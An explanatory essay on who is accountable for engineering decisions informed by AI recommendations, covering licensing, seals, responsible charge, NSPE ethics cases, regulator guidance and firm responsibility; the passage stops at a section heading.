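# Who Is Accountable for an Engineering Decision Informed by an AI Recommendation

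## What AI tools recommend in engineering firms and who already signs for the work

An engineering decision settles something physical, such as the depth of a beam, the repair of a cracked turbine blade, or the day a reactor returns to service. Where a mistake could hurt people, the law or a regulator usually requires a qualified person to take responsibility for the decision. Firms doing such work now also use AI decision-support tools, which are software that uses a learned model to produce a recommendation, draft or ranking that a person may accept, change or reject. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. When its output shapes a design, the firm still needs a decision owner, a named person who must be able to justify the decision and has the authority to change or refuse it. People disagree about who that should be, and to follow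 the disagreement, readers need to know what the tools do and who already signs for which decisions.

Most engineering work follows the same steps. A client or a regulation sets a requirement, an engineer produces calculations or drawings to meet it, a checker reviews them, a senior engineer approves them, and a contractor builds the result or an operator runs it. AI tools are used at different steps, and the step affects who can catch a mistake.

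### Three kinds of tool

Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, distinguish conventional models, which typically perform a single prediction task, from agentic systems, which combine a language model with memory, planning and the use of other software. Generative tools fall somewhere between the two, since they produce text, drawings or code on request but leave the next step to the user.

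Sweden's Ringhals nuclear plant began using a predictive model in June 2025 to screen ultrasound data from reactor lid inspections. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States developed the model with the Finnish company Trueflaw. The steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 small openings for the tubes through which operators control the reaction, and inspectors use ultrasound to search these openings for cracks. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), an analyst reads the equivalent of four miles of data for each lid, and a real sign of a crack may take up a quarter of an inch of it. In field trials, the model flagged about 3% of the data on average. Human experts review the flagged areas and make the final decisions, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT).

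The recommendation therefore arrives before any analyst has looked at the data. Vattenfall, which runs the plant, chose that arrangement to shorten its outages, and an EPRI manager thought it an aggressive first step. At first the analysts distrusted the model and read all the data anyway, but by the second outage they relied on the screening from the start. An analyst who works that way decides only about the flagged 3% and accepts the rest because the model didn't flag it, although the analyst can still open the whole dataset. The regulatory burden also depends on where the model is used in the inspection process. EPRI tells utilities that, after training, they need no qualification to use the technique as a backup to the ordinary inspection.

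Screening models can miss flaws or raise false alarms. In tests sponsored by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, one ultrasonic model missed flaws, while another found them all but raised more false alarms. Other predictive tools help people decide what to do about damage they have already found. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026) describes a model that scores repair priority from images. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes a system for defects that the repair manual does not cover. Experts used to rule on these case by case, and the system fits decision trees to their past rulings to recommend the next one.

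The American nuclear industry also offers a well-documented example of a generative tool. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that a tool from Everstar turned preliminary safety documents into a chapter of a reactor licence application, producing 208 pages in about a day. The Department of Energy, which ran the demonstration with two national laboratories, Microsoft and Everstar, said a team usually takes four to six weeks. An expert reviewer likened the result to a "Revision 0 document", a first issue for others to mark up. The tool does the drafting, and all the later work remains, including a competent reading of the 208 pages.

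Henderson Engineers, an American design firm, uses AI to lay out a basic electrical design for a room of workstations, placing receptacles, luminaires and Ethernet drops, according to EC&M's *Inside the Electrical Industry's AI Learning Curve*. For calculations, the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*, British guidance on large language models, advises engineers to ask for one formula at a time, with its clause number, and to work the numbers themselves. Models may invent clauses. The Institution illustrated this warning with GPT-4 output that it verified in June 2025. Newer models calculate better, but the Institution's advice that a person must find the clause in the actual code still applies.

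Agents take over several consecutive steps. To analyse a frame by computer, an engineer must define coordinates, connect the members, fix the supports, assign materials and apply loads, and a realistic model can need hundreds or thousands of these steps. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the job among modules for planning, geometry, loads and translation into code. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) generates input files for three established analysis programs, OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS, from a plain-language description of the structure. The engineer then inspects and validates the model. These are research systems, but firms that adopt them will face a difficulty at this stage. The engineer first sees the work after the system has made many small choices,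 and if a support condition in the geometry is wrong, the error will carry unnoticed into every force calculated from it.

Some agents carry out more steps of the engineering process. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) mentions MASSE, a system that retrieves the building code, simulates the structure and verifies its safety. The same software then does both the calculation and the check. An independent check must come from a person or method that did not rely on the recommendation being checked, so a system that verifies its own design does not provide one.

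### The people on the path

At Ringhals the roles are unusually easy to tell apart. Trueflaw and EPRI built the tool, so they count here as its vendors. Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and its analysts judged the flagged data. The Swedish Qualification Centre decided whether the method was fit for use. In the blind part of the qualification test, the model had to find every known flaw in metal samples before the human examiners could begin their part.

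More people are involved in a design office's decisions. The engineer who uses the tool writes the request and accepts or edits the answer. The checker reviews the work, and the approving engineer releases it for construction. In American building work, the approving engineer is often the engineer of record. *Clarifying Engineer of Record and Insurance Consultant Responsibilities* (Provenghi, 2026) describes the engineer of record as responsible for design and permitting. The project manager controls the hours and the deadline, and therefore, in practice, how long anyone can spend checking. Executives decide which tools the firm buys and what its staff may do with them. The client pays for the work and is affected by how it turns out, and the regulator may refuse to approve it.

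Firms can blur these roles. The engineering company Aecom became its own vendor when it bought the AI design start-up Consigli for a reported $390 million (AEC Magazine, *Aecom acquires AI start-up Consigli*). Checkers can also lose their independence. British highway standards sort checks into categories 0 to 3, and categories 2 and 3 require independent processes and tools as well as independent people. The Institution of Structural Engineers concludes that the checker on such work must not use the designer's language model or any product built on the same underlying model. Many in-house tools are built on a commercial model, so a firm may break this rule without knowing it.

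Escalation means passing a decision, under a stated rule, to a named person with more authority or competence before it takes effect. A decision record is the stored account of what the tool recommended, what people checked, who decided and why.

### Task, accountability and liability

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101* (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers in Ontario, describes a case that shows the difference between three everyday meanings of "responsible". An engineer in training uploads the firm's standard design specification to a generative AI platform and asks for a version that suits one project. A senior engineer checks the project-specific sections and approves the revision, but the tool has also altered a standard passage that should never change. Nobody notices until the project needs a change order, a paid amendment to the construction contract, and the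 client is upset.

The trainee was responsible for the editing. The senior engineer is accountable, which means having a duty to explain and justify the decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm. Longo and colleagues do not say who pays the extra cost in their hypothetical, but clients ordinarily contract with the firm, so a claim for that cost would usually go to the firm. A different contract could make someone else liable without changing who did the editing or who must explain the approval. The senior engineer's review would have been sensible for a human draft, because a trainee editing by hand rarely rewrites clauses that nobody asked about.

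### Licence, seal and standard of care

A licence is a public body's permission to practise engineering. Engineers earn it through education, supervised experience and usually examinations, and the body can discipline them or revoke it. In the United States and Canada, states and provinces run this system, and many Canadian provinces also license firms, which are then called permit holders. Britain lets anyone do most engineering work and relies on professional institutions, which award the title of chartered engineer. The Institution of Structural Engineers asks that a "chartered (or professionally licensed) engineer" check any work issued for review and accept responsibility for its correctness. Software holds no licence in either system, so no board can discipline it.

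The seal is the licensed engineer's stamp and signature on a document. In Ontario, according to Longo and colleagues, it signifies that the engineer personally performed or supervised the work. North American licensing rules call this condition responsible charge, meaning the engineer's direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who seals a drawing therefore attests to how it was produced as well as to its correctness, and sealing a faultless drawing without having done or supervised the work is still a false attestation. Longo and colleagues fear that engineers who hand routine work to AI will keep all of the legal accountability but lose the proficiency they need to fulfill it. They also write in the guide that those who produce a system and those who deploy it often share liability for its errors. These two claims are compatible if accountability is distinguished from liability.

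Courts judge an engineer's negligence against the standard of care, which is the skill and diligence that a reasonably prudent engineer would use in the same circumstances. A careful engineer can therefore be wrong without being negligent. The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of an American association of engineering companies, interviewed 21 leaders from firms, clients, vendors, insurers, the law and licensing for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026). The lawyers and insurers held that a false AI output creates liability only when it influences a decision without appropriate review. A few participants also expected the standard to change, so that lawyers may one day ask why a firm did not use AI to review its work. These are informed opinions from a deliberately chosen group, and the Institute describes the law as unsettled.

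### How far AI tools differ from earlier software

Several of the same interviewees said that AI is no different from any other engineering tool, because engineers have always had to validate their software's output. This seems right about the engineer's duty, but it is less convincing as a description of what validation now involves.

Generative models are less repeatable than conventional engineering software. Finite element analysis divides a structure into small pieces and solves for the behaviour of each, and a conventional program given the same input will for practical purposes return the same answer. Generative models are probabilistic, so the same request can produce a different answer the next time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore gave each model five trials at every finite element task, and the best model working in a single pass succeeded in 87.1%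 of trials. The paper also estimates the chance of at least one success in three trials. If failures were independent and all tasks equally hard, that chance would be 1 − 0.129³, or about 99.8%, but failures tend to cluster on hard tasks, so the true figure is lower. The study could also check each answer against known results, whereas an engineer with three conflicting answers and no known result still has to work out which one is right.

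Not all AI models vary in their output, however. EPRI and Trueflaw's model is "frozen" after qualification and always gives the same output for the same data. Older software was not exact either. Finite element results have always contained errors from dividing the geometry into pieces, from incomplete convergence and from rounding, but the causes of these errors are in textbooks, and engineers can estimate their size.

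Training data is harder to examine. Longo and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts the remaining fatigue life of steel bridge members. Its training data probably comes from certain bridge types, loads and climates, and an engineer needs to know which ones to judge whether a prediction applies to the bridge at hand. Vendors of general-purpose models seldom disclose this information. Commercial analysis programs have long been closed source too, but engineers could look up the published method and repeat a simple case by hand, whereas a learned model has no such method to look up. There are exceptions here too. The developers of the maintenance system chose decision trees because people can follow them, and bridge owners were using rule-based priority scores well before anyone trained a model to rank damage.

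A firm can test and keep an installed, numbered version of a program, but a vendor that hosts a model on its own servers can change it without notice, leaving the firm with a validation of a model it no longer uses. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI told EPRI Journal that if the inspection model kept evolving in the field, "qualification would be impossible". Ordinary cloud software poses a milder form of this problem. The Construction Index's *Building confidence in AI* warns that vendors may raise the price of a tool or withdraw it, and that "the computer told us to do it" will be no defence in court.

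### Four candidates for ownership

Longo and colleagues imagine a municipality that uses AI to sort building permit applications. The system may delay a sound application or miss a danger to future occupants, and the vendor, the municipality or the plan examiner could be accountable for the error. They want the municipality to think this through when it adopts the system. They say this often means treating the output as a recommendation for a human to approve, which keeps accountability clear but reduces automation.

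There are four positions on who is accountable for an engineering decision informed by an AI recommendation. The most traditional is that the engineer who approves the decision is accountable for it, whatever tools contributed. Others hold the firm accountable, because it chose the tool, set the deadline and decided who would check the work. Some argue that the vendor must share accountability, because it built the model and can change it. Finally, some hold that people can't be accountable for decisions they don't really control, so if the person who signs lacks the knowledge, time or authority to refuse, nobody is accountable.

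## The view that the approving engineer owns the decision

The oldest position on who should own an AI-informed decision is that the engineer who approves the work and seals the drawing owns the decision, and cannot pass the blame to the tool. This is because a licensing board has examined that engineer, and can question them and take away their licence, even if software produced the first version.

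This view makes investigations much simpler. Suppose a learned model omits a fire exit from a floor plan. Nobody may find out why, because the vendor keeps the training data private or has since replaced the model. A licensing board can still decide the case, because it only has to determine whether the engineer controlled the work. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a binding state regulation, requires the engineer to demonstrate that control.

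Licensing also gives engineers some independence from the people who pay them. If someone overrules a North Carolina engineer's judgment in a way that endangers the public, the engineer must warn the employer, the client, other affected parties and any appropriate regulator. A manager who wants to rush out an AI tool's cheaper design therefore has to deal with an engineer who must object if it endangers the public and who could lose their licence for failing to do so.

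People use this system. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a set of training slides from the North Carolina board, reports 164 cases in fiscal year 2025, and 47% of the engineering cases came from members of the public. The slides also report that forged seals are increasing nationally, often with real licence numbers and often on work that clients bought through freelancer websites, and that forgers have used AI to make fraudulent documents. A forged seal names someone who never saw the drawing, so the position works only where clients and officials can tell a genuine seal from a false one.

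### What responsible charge demands

Before sealing anything, a North Carolina engineer must have been in responsible charge of it. Under paragraph (d) of the state's regulation, 21 NCAC 56 .0701, that means having full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. The engineer must also:

1. have and use the authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, both while it is in progress and when it is finished;
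2. know personally what the work covers, and what its needs, limits and special requirements are;
3. be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show command of them;
4. accept full responsibility for the work.

The engineer has to demonstrate all this and keep the calculations, drawings and other records. Two or more professionals may seal the same document if a note under the seal states which subject each is responsible for, so each part of a shared drawing still has one accountable professional.

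This wording dates from May 2024. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explains that engineers could previously take responsible charge only of work by their own employees. Now they can also take responsible charge of work by subcontractors and other outsiders. The board proposed another amendment to the regulation in its *Notice of Text* (2025), but that amendment concerned only the reporting of discipline in other states, and Evans was still teaching the same four demands in 2026.

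Read literally, the four demands apply when an engineer delegates tasks "to others", takes over a colleague's unfinished work or adopts a plan that an engineer from elsewhere has sealed. The regulation does not mention software, but the North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) apply the demands to every use of AI in engineering services. This leaves little room for an engineer to argue that running a program is doing the work oneself and so involves no delegation. The guidelines also require the engineer to be capable of reproducing the output without any AI program, but not to actually redo the work by hand.

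California defines "responsible charge" a little differently in section 404.1 of the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (2023). The engineer in responsible charge "makes or reviews and approves" the decisions that could create a hazard to life, health, property or public welfare. Before using technical recommendations "provided by others", the engineer must determine whether they apply to the project. "Others" presumably meant people, but the phrase fits an AI recommendation well.

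The California regulation also requires the engineer who signs to be able to answer questions from licensed engineers in the same field, in enough detail to leave little doubt about the engineer's technical knowledge of the work. The engineer must show enough knowledge to have made the decision, or to have reviewed and approved it, but need not defend it as in a dispute. If an engineer adopts a beam spacing from an AI tool and another structural engineer asks why it suits the building, "the software chose it" would not meet this requirement, even if the spacing was good. The state's *Professional Engineers Act* (2025) likewise defines responsible charge in terms of "independent judgment".

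### One engineer, two reviews

The best-known application of these ideas to AI is Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American membership association. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on real or hypothetical cases to guide engineers, but it has no power over their licences. The case also appeared in a 2025 issue of the society's magazine as *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice*.

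Engineer A is a licensed environmental engineer with several years of experience. Client W wants a report on a newly recognised groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site that Engineer A has watched for over a year. The client also wants plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A is technically strong but unsure as a writer, and used to rely on Engineer B, a mentor and supervisor who has just retired, to review drafts. Engineer A uses open-source AI software to write a first draft of the report, and an AI drafting tool that is new to the market and unfamiliar to Engineer A to produce a preliminary design.

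After a few rounds of prompting, Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing the key facts with journal articles, searching for existing text that matches its phrasing, and rewording some passages. Engineer A sends the report to the client under seal, marked as a draft, without mentioning AI. The engineer gives the design only a cursory review and makes some adjustments for the site. Client W is satisfied with the report, apart from small edits, but remarks that it reads as if two people had written it. The client finds that the design has misaligned dimensions and lacks some safety features required by local regulations.

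The Board first considered the report. It found that the report remained under Engineer A's "direction and control", the phrase NSPE's code of ethics uses for work an engineer may sign, because Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the draft much as one would check an intern's. But the Board faulted the report for lacking citations to technical authorities, and Engineer A for putting the client's private information into the software without permission, which it compared to placing the information in the public domain. That concern is fair for a public service, but a firm can also run open-source software on its own computers without exposing the information.

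For the design, the Board relied on two older opinions. Case 86-2 concerned a chief engineer who sealed his staff's plans without checking them in detail, because there were too many projects and he trusted the people he had hired. The Board condemned this in 1986, and read "direction" and "control" so strictly that an engineer would have had to carry out every task personally. Practising engineers objected that nobody worked like that. The Board softened its reading in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, which considered whether engineers could seal drawings prepared with computer-aided drafting and design software. The Board allowed engineers to seal plans they had not prepared if they had "checked and reviewed" them "in some detail". It also warned that engineers who trust the system may be tempted to adopt a solution they neither prepared nor fully understand.

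The other precedent, Case 98-3, is NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998). A chemical engineer with no construction experience buys a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, then starts offering design services. The Board found this unethical and compared relying on the disc to buying a certificate from a diploma mill. It held that technology must never replace engineering judgment.

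Engineer A differed from the chemical engineer in being competent. The fault lay in relying on the plans without proper oversight, at a time when Engineer B was no longer there to catch mistakes. The Board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical, because of the thorough review, and partly unethical, because of the missing permission and citations.
2. Using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself. Failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output, before sealing the document and giving it to the client, was.
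3. Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant part in the final product.

The third conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Board's earlier discussion, which said that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under section III.9 of the code, the section on giving credit for engineering work. Section III.9 is phrased as an obligation, so if it covers AI, Engineer A did have a duty to disclose. Perhaps the Board meant only that disclosure is good practice, since it also noted that no universal guideline requires it. The opinion therefore gives engineers two answers on whether to tell a client about AI use, and disclosing is safer. Even if the engineer is accountable for the whole decision, the client has reason to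 know which tools were involved, because accountability includes a duty to explain, and a client who does not know about the AI will not think to ask how the engineer checked it.

A smaller mismatch is that Engineer A seals only the report in the facts but is condemned in the second conclusion for sealing the design. If Engineer A never sealed the design, the offence was poor supervision, not false attestation.

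The case illustrates the position well because the same engineer is accountable for both documents, and the Board reached different verdicts largely because the engineer checked them differently. It is also an easy case, because the errors in the design were plain enough for the client to notice and a competent engineer who looked properly would have found them. The Board did not have to rule on an error that a thorough review would miss.

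### How much legal force the view has

Most bodies that have written about AI in engineering hold that the approving engineer owns the decision. They usually do so in advisory documents. The binding rules behind those documents cover engineers' work in general and contain little or nothing about AI.

The widest American endorsement of this view comes from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are 69 licensing boards. In 2025 it adopted Position Statement 6.10, under which licensed professionals "retain ultimate responsibility for decisions". They must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and they must independently check its outputs before implementation. The results should be verifiable, with the methods, data sources and assumptions documented. NCEES also discussed AI in its workshops for engineers at that year's annual meeting,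 which delegates from 67 boards attended, according to its *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025).

None of this binds an engineer until a state acts on it. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees a letter enclosing the statement, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), for "awareness and consideration". The letter told them that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule. NCEES asks member boards to develop their own specific guidelines or rules.

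The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treated AI as a tool like any other software in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). Engineers may use it if they review the output, stay within their established competence and protect clients' confidential data, and they are "ultimately responsible" for whatever they seal. The board concluded that the existing statute and rules were adequate, and promised to amend the advisory if circumstances warranted it.

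The Texas board appears to have kept this position. Michael Sims, whom the advisory names as the board's director of compliance and enforcement, took the same view in a December 2025 article. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, cited him with approval in the June 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* and did not suggest that the Texas position had changed. Cornett wants investigators to ask whether AI was the right tool, whether it was used in the right way under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output, instead of asking whether the engineer used AI.

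The position is also held outside North America. In July 2026 Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, issued *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues. They write that an engineer's responsibility for approved work is personal and "cannot be delegated to tools or systems". They recommend stricter checks for riskier uses of AI. Tidying up text needs a basic review, and a draft technical summary needs a competent engineer to compare it with known data or standards. Anything that influences a design decision or a formal approval needs verification and validation, traceable sources and independent review.

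Cortis and colleagues also state that the presence of AI does not transfer liability. This is a sensible warning to engineers, but an advice note cannot establish it as law, because contracts and courts determine who is liable.

New Jersey may eventually turn guidance into rules. Assembly Bill A4731, introduced on March 10, 2026, would give the director of the state's Division of Consumer Affairs six months after enactment to write a model policy on generative AI for the professions the division regulates. Each licensing board, including the engineers', would then have nine months, or until its next scheduled meeting after that, to adopt the policy with whatever changes its profession needs. According to a commentary on Mondaq from this autumn, two Assembly committees have advanced the bill, which is now before the Appropriations Committee, and neither chamber has passed it. The bill defines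 no AI violation and sets no penalty. The boards would also have to decide when an appeal to "professional judgment" reflects a real review and when it hides the lack of one, a question the commentary raises.

### When the tool writes the first draft

The main difficulty for this position is its own definition of responsible charge. NSPE requires the engineer to be active from conception to completion. Under its position statement *Responsible Charge*, an engineer who reviews drawings after they are prepared, without being involved in their design and development, has not been in responsible charge. The statement is old, and an earlier copy carries a sunset date of September 2022, but NSPE still publishes it and the Board relied on it in Case 24-2. Many AI tools, however, produce a finished draft for an engineer to review in this way. On a strict reading, an engineer who asks for a floor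 layout, receives a complete one and checks every line would still not be allowed to seal it.

Other authorities are more lenient. In California, the engineer may review and approve decisions instead of making them. Case 90-6 permits sealing after a reasonably detailed check, although the Board also expected the engineer to direct and control the work. NSPE's *Signing/Sealing Documents Following Company Reorganization* describes an earlier case in which technicians inspected and photographed sites with no engineer present. The Board found it ethical for an engineer competent in the field to certify the evaluations after carefully reviewing the technicians' material. Even in Case 24-2, the Board accepted the AI-drafted report largely because of what Engineer A did after the draft existed.

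These rulings are easier to reconcile if responsible charge applies mainly to the engineering decisions in a document and less to its wording. Engineer A had followed the site for a year and was competent to interpret the monitoring data, so the software could draft the report without making many engineering decisions. In the design, the layout, dimensions and choice of safety features were engineering decisions, and the tool had produced a version of all of them before Engineer A looked. The Board does not state this distinction explicitly, but it explains why a late review was enough for the report and would have been a weak basis for sealing the design, even if Engineer A had been more careful.

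Suppose an engineer asks a tool for a footbridge design, gets a steel truss, and confirms that every member is strong enough. Even if that review is excellent, nobody has considered whether a truss was the right choice for that span and ground. California lists the selection and comparison of alternatives among the decisions that belong to the engineer in responsible charge. But a tool that returns a single design has already made that selection, and the drawing doesn't show any rejected options, so the engineer can't review or approve that decision.

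The position can still hold despite this difficulty if the engineer is involved before the tool produces a draft. If the engineer studies the ground, sets the loads, compares a truss with a beam bridge, and then asks the tool to work out the truss, the engineer has taken part in the design. The tool still produces the first draft of the drawings, but the engineer has made the initial choice of a truss. The engineer has to do this early thinking without the tool, or at least ask it for several options and compare them, which takes some of the time the firm hoped to save.

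### Supervising a tool as one supervises an intern

In Case 24-2, the Board answers by comparing the tool with an engineering intern. Interns have always produced first drafts, and no one thinks a senior engineer loses responsible charge by letting them. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, considers and challenges the draft, makes sure they understand it, and accepts it only when it meets their own standards and the profession's. If an engineer treats the tool the same way, the argument goes, the old rule needs no change.

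This is good advice on how to work. It rules out what Engineer A did with the design, and it puts the engineer's effort at the beginning as well as the end. Whether it also shows that the engineer is in responsible charge depends on how closely supervising software resembles supervising a person. Tripp's article reprints ten questions that a former member of the North Carolina board wrote in 2016 for engineers to test their own supervision. An engineer using a drafting tool can honestly answer yes to several of them, because the engineer sets the criteria, can require changes, and is competent in the field.

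Other questions on the list are awkward to apply to an AI tool. One is whether the engineer trained the individual, but the vendor trained the tool. Another is whether the engineer knows the individual's capabilities and methods. After a year together, a supervisor knows that a particular intern is careful with loads but careless with units, and checks accordingly. A general-purpose model's weaknesses are harder to learn, and the vendor may change the model after the engineer has learned them. The model also makes mistakes where a person would not, as in the Ontario example, where the tool rewrote a standard clause that nobody had asked it to change.

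Another question on the list is whether the engineer spent enough time during the work to understand its details. An intern takes days to produce a design, so a supervisor can notice on the second day that the supports are wrong. A tool that finishes in minutes leaves almost no work in progress to supervise, although North Carolina's rule covers work in progress as well as the final product. Firms can restore some of that supervision by splitting the job into stages and having an engineer approve each one, much as British structural engineers are told to request one formula at a time. With an agent that runs through hundreds of steps, this means deciding in advance where it must stop for approval. NSPE's AI Workgroup is still examining what agents mean for engineers' obligations, according to the announcement of *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), an NSPE web event planned for October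 14.

Interns can also usually give an informative answer when asked why they did something. If an intern says that the beam is deeper than usual because the architect mentioned a future roof garden, the supervisor learns a reason they can check. A language model will answer the same question fluently, but its explanation is also generated text and may have little to do with how it produced the first answer. Cortis and colleagues list confident but incorrect responses among these systems' common failures. Challenging the tool, as the Board recommends, is therefore less useful than challenging a person, unless the engineer checks the reply against something other than the tool.

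Interns also have a conscience and a career. An intern who thinks the brief is unsafe can say so, while a generative tool will often complete the request anyway. The Board partly admits the limits of its comparison when it describes critical discussion, mentorship and professional development as things that AI cannot replicate. Engineer A had lost all three when Engineer B retired, and needed someone to review the work, but the software produced drafts instead. Cornett's motto for investigators, "supervise your intern, monitor your AI", is perhaps more accurate than the Board's comparison because "monitor" is a weaker word than "supervise", but the licensing rules require supervision, which is a problem for this view.

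The comparison sometimes favours the AI tool. The developers of the Ringhals ultrasound model had to test it on a set of samples with known flaws before it could be used in inspections, and then they froze it, so its users can know its capabilities better than they know most colleagues'. No employer tests an intern that way. The intern comparison fails mainly for general-purpose generative tools, especially those that a vendor hosts and updates.

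North Carolina's demand that the engineer be able to reproduce the output without AI is a better safeguard than the comparison because it does not depend on how the tool works. The demand must mean reaching the same engineering result, since even a generative model may not produce the same words twice. An engineer can do that for a beam calculation or a room layout, but it is doubtful when software searches through thousands of possible structures and recommends one. The engineer can check that the chosen structure is safe, but could not repeat the search by hand or confirm that the software missed nothing better. A busy engineer who is able to reproduce a result also may not check it, and experiments on reviewers offer evidence of how often people do.

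Supporters of this view say that an engineer who cannot supervise, understand or reproduce the work must refuse to seal it. An engineer who seals it anyway has broken the rule on responsible charge and must answer for that as well as for the design. This makes a named engineer answerable for every sealed drawing, but it does not ensure that the engineer can justify the decision, which its owner must be able to do. After that cursory review, Engineer A was the one to blame for the missing safety features but could not have explained to Client W how the design came to omit them.

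## The view that the firm owns the decision

The case for firm ownership is that whoever sets the conditions in which an engineer decides, and profits from them, should answer for the result. The approving engineer can refuse to seal a bad design, but by the time the drawing arrives, executives have usually chosen the AI tool, a project manager has set the deadline, and someone has decided who will check the work and for how long. If the tool cuts a ten-day job to two days, the firm also keeps much of the saving.

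Suppose a checker works 40 hours a week and reviews ten designs, spending four hours on each. The firm buys a tool that doubles the number of designs but doesn't hire another checker. Each design now gets two hours, so a mistake that takes three hours to find will reach the building site, even though nobody told the checker to be less careful. The chief engineer in NSPE's Case 86-2 also had too many projects to check in detail, and a supporter of firm ownership would hold the firm responsible for his workload.

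A firm can also detect patterns of error that a single engineer can't. Suppose a tool applies the wrong load factor once in every 200 uses. An engineer who uses it 20 times a year will encounter the error about once a decade and may well take it for a fluke. A firm with 100 such engineers will encounter it about ten times a year, so it can spot the pattern if it collects their reports. It can then withdraw the tool from every office, which no project engineer has the power to do.

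However, a decision owner has to be a named person, because a firm can't itself answer questions about a beam. The claim that the firm owns a decision is therefore incomplete until the firm says which of its people will answer for it.

### What the industry interviews support

The ACEC Research Institute study of August 2026 is the most direct evidence on who people in American engineering think is responsible. Across all six groups in its 21 interviews, from engineering firms to licensing authorities, interviewees consistently said that responsibility for engineering decisions stays with the engineering firm and the licensed professionals who oversee the work. The Institute doesn't explain how the two share it, and in other passages it mentions only the licensed engineer. On this view the AI tool isn't responsible, but the finding doesn't settle whether the engineer or the firm should bear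 primary responsibility.

The study's findings on what goes wrong more clearly support the view that the firm owns the decision. The Institute concludes that AI risk is "fundamentally organizational rather than purely technological". It advises executives to assign accountability for AI at their own level, engineering leaders to rewrite their quality procedures to cover AI-assisted work, and project leaders to keep schedule pressure from compromising engineering judgment. One leader of a large firm said that many firms seemed to adopt AI because they feared falling behind competitors, without much thought about where it was useful. An engineer given a tool bought for that reason had no say in the purchase.

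The Institute says it did not set out to measure how common these views are, and it asks readers to treat the participants' agreement as a set of common themes, not as a statistic about the industry. It also used AI-assisted tools to analyse the interviews and draft the text, while the author kept responsibility for the conclusions. The Institute bases its claim that reliable AI depends on reliable organisations on the finding that organisations with disciplined governance and robust checking expressed greater confidence in adopting AI. Nobody counted these organisations' errors, so their confidence does not show that they are careful.

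### Full responsibility for engineer and firm alike

Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), a Canadian provincial regulator, licenses firms as well as individuals. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), which its board approved in May, holds both professional members and permit holders "fully responsible" for the outcomes of work in which they use AI, but assigns them different duties.

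The professional member, the licensed individual, stays fully responsible for the results, whatever method produced them. Members must verify AI outputs independently, by traditional methods or professional judgment, and can't use the software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. The permit holder must decide which tools and workflows its staff may use, set up quality assurance for AI outputs, and audit its AI systems regularly. It must also give members the training and resources to understand the tools, make sure employees follow the guideline, and deal with those who don't.

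Two parties can both be fully responsible if each answers for a different failure. For example, a firm might approve a tool for designing retaining walls without testing it on soft clay, and an engineer might then seal the design of an unsafe wall in soft clay after a hasty check. Neither the firm's approval of the tool nor the engineer's seal excuses the other party's failure. A regulator that licenses only individuals could discipline the engineer but not the firm.

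When someone complains about work that involved AI, PEGNL's Complaints Authorization Committee considers different evidence for different tools. For a model built in-house, the member or firm must show where the data came from, how they verified it and the outputs, and how a qualified professional reviewed the results. Users of commercial language models usually can't trace the training data, so they must show that they looked into the vendor, chose a suitable tool and assessed any documents the tool drew on. They must also review the output more thoroughly to make up for what they can't see. PEGNL also expects users to test a tool on problems with known answers and check how it responds when the inputs change, although it accepts that full verification may be impractical for most language models. An engineer working alone would have to fit this work around deadlines, whereas a firm can do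 much of it once for all its engineers.

PEGNL warns that ignoring its guideline could lead to discipline, but it leaves liability to the courts. The guideline's main weakness, for the view that the firm owns the decision, is that its list of firms' duties doesn't mention deadlines or checking hours. The resources that firms must provide are for understanding the tools. An overworked checker could appeal to another clause, which requires both members and permit holders to reduce the risks of AI in applications such as structural design, for example through mandatory review or manual checks. But that clause doesn't require the firm to allow enough time for checking.

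### What surveyors' firms must do

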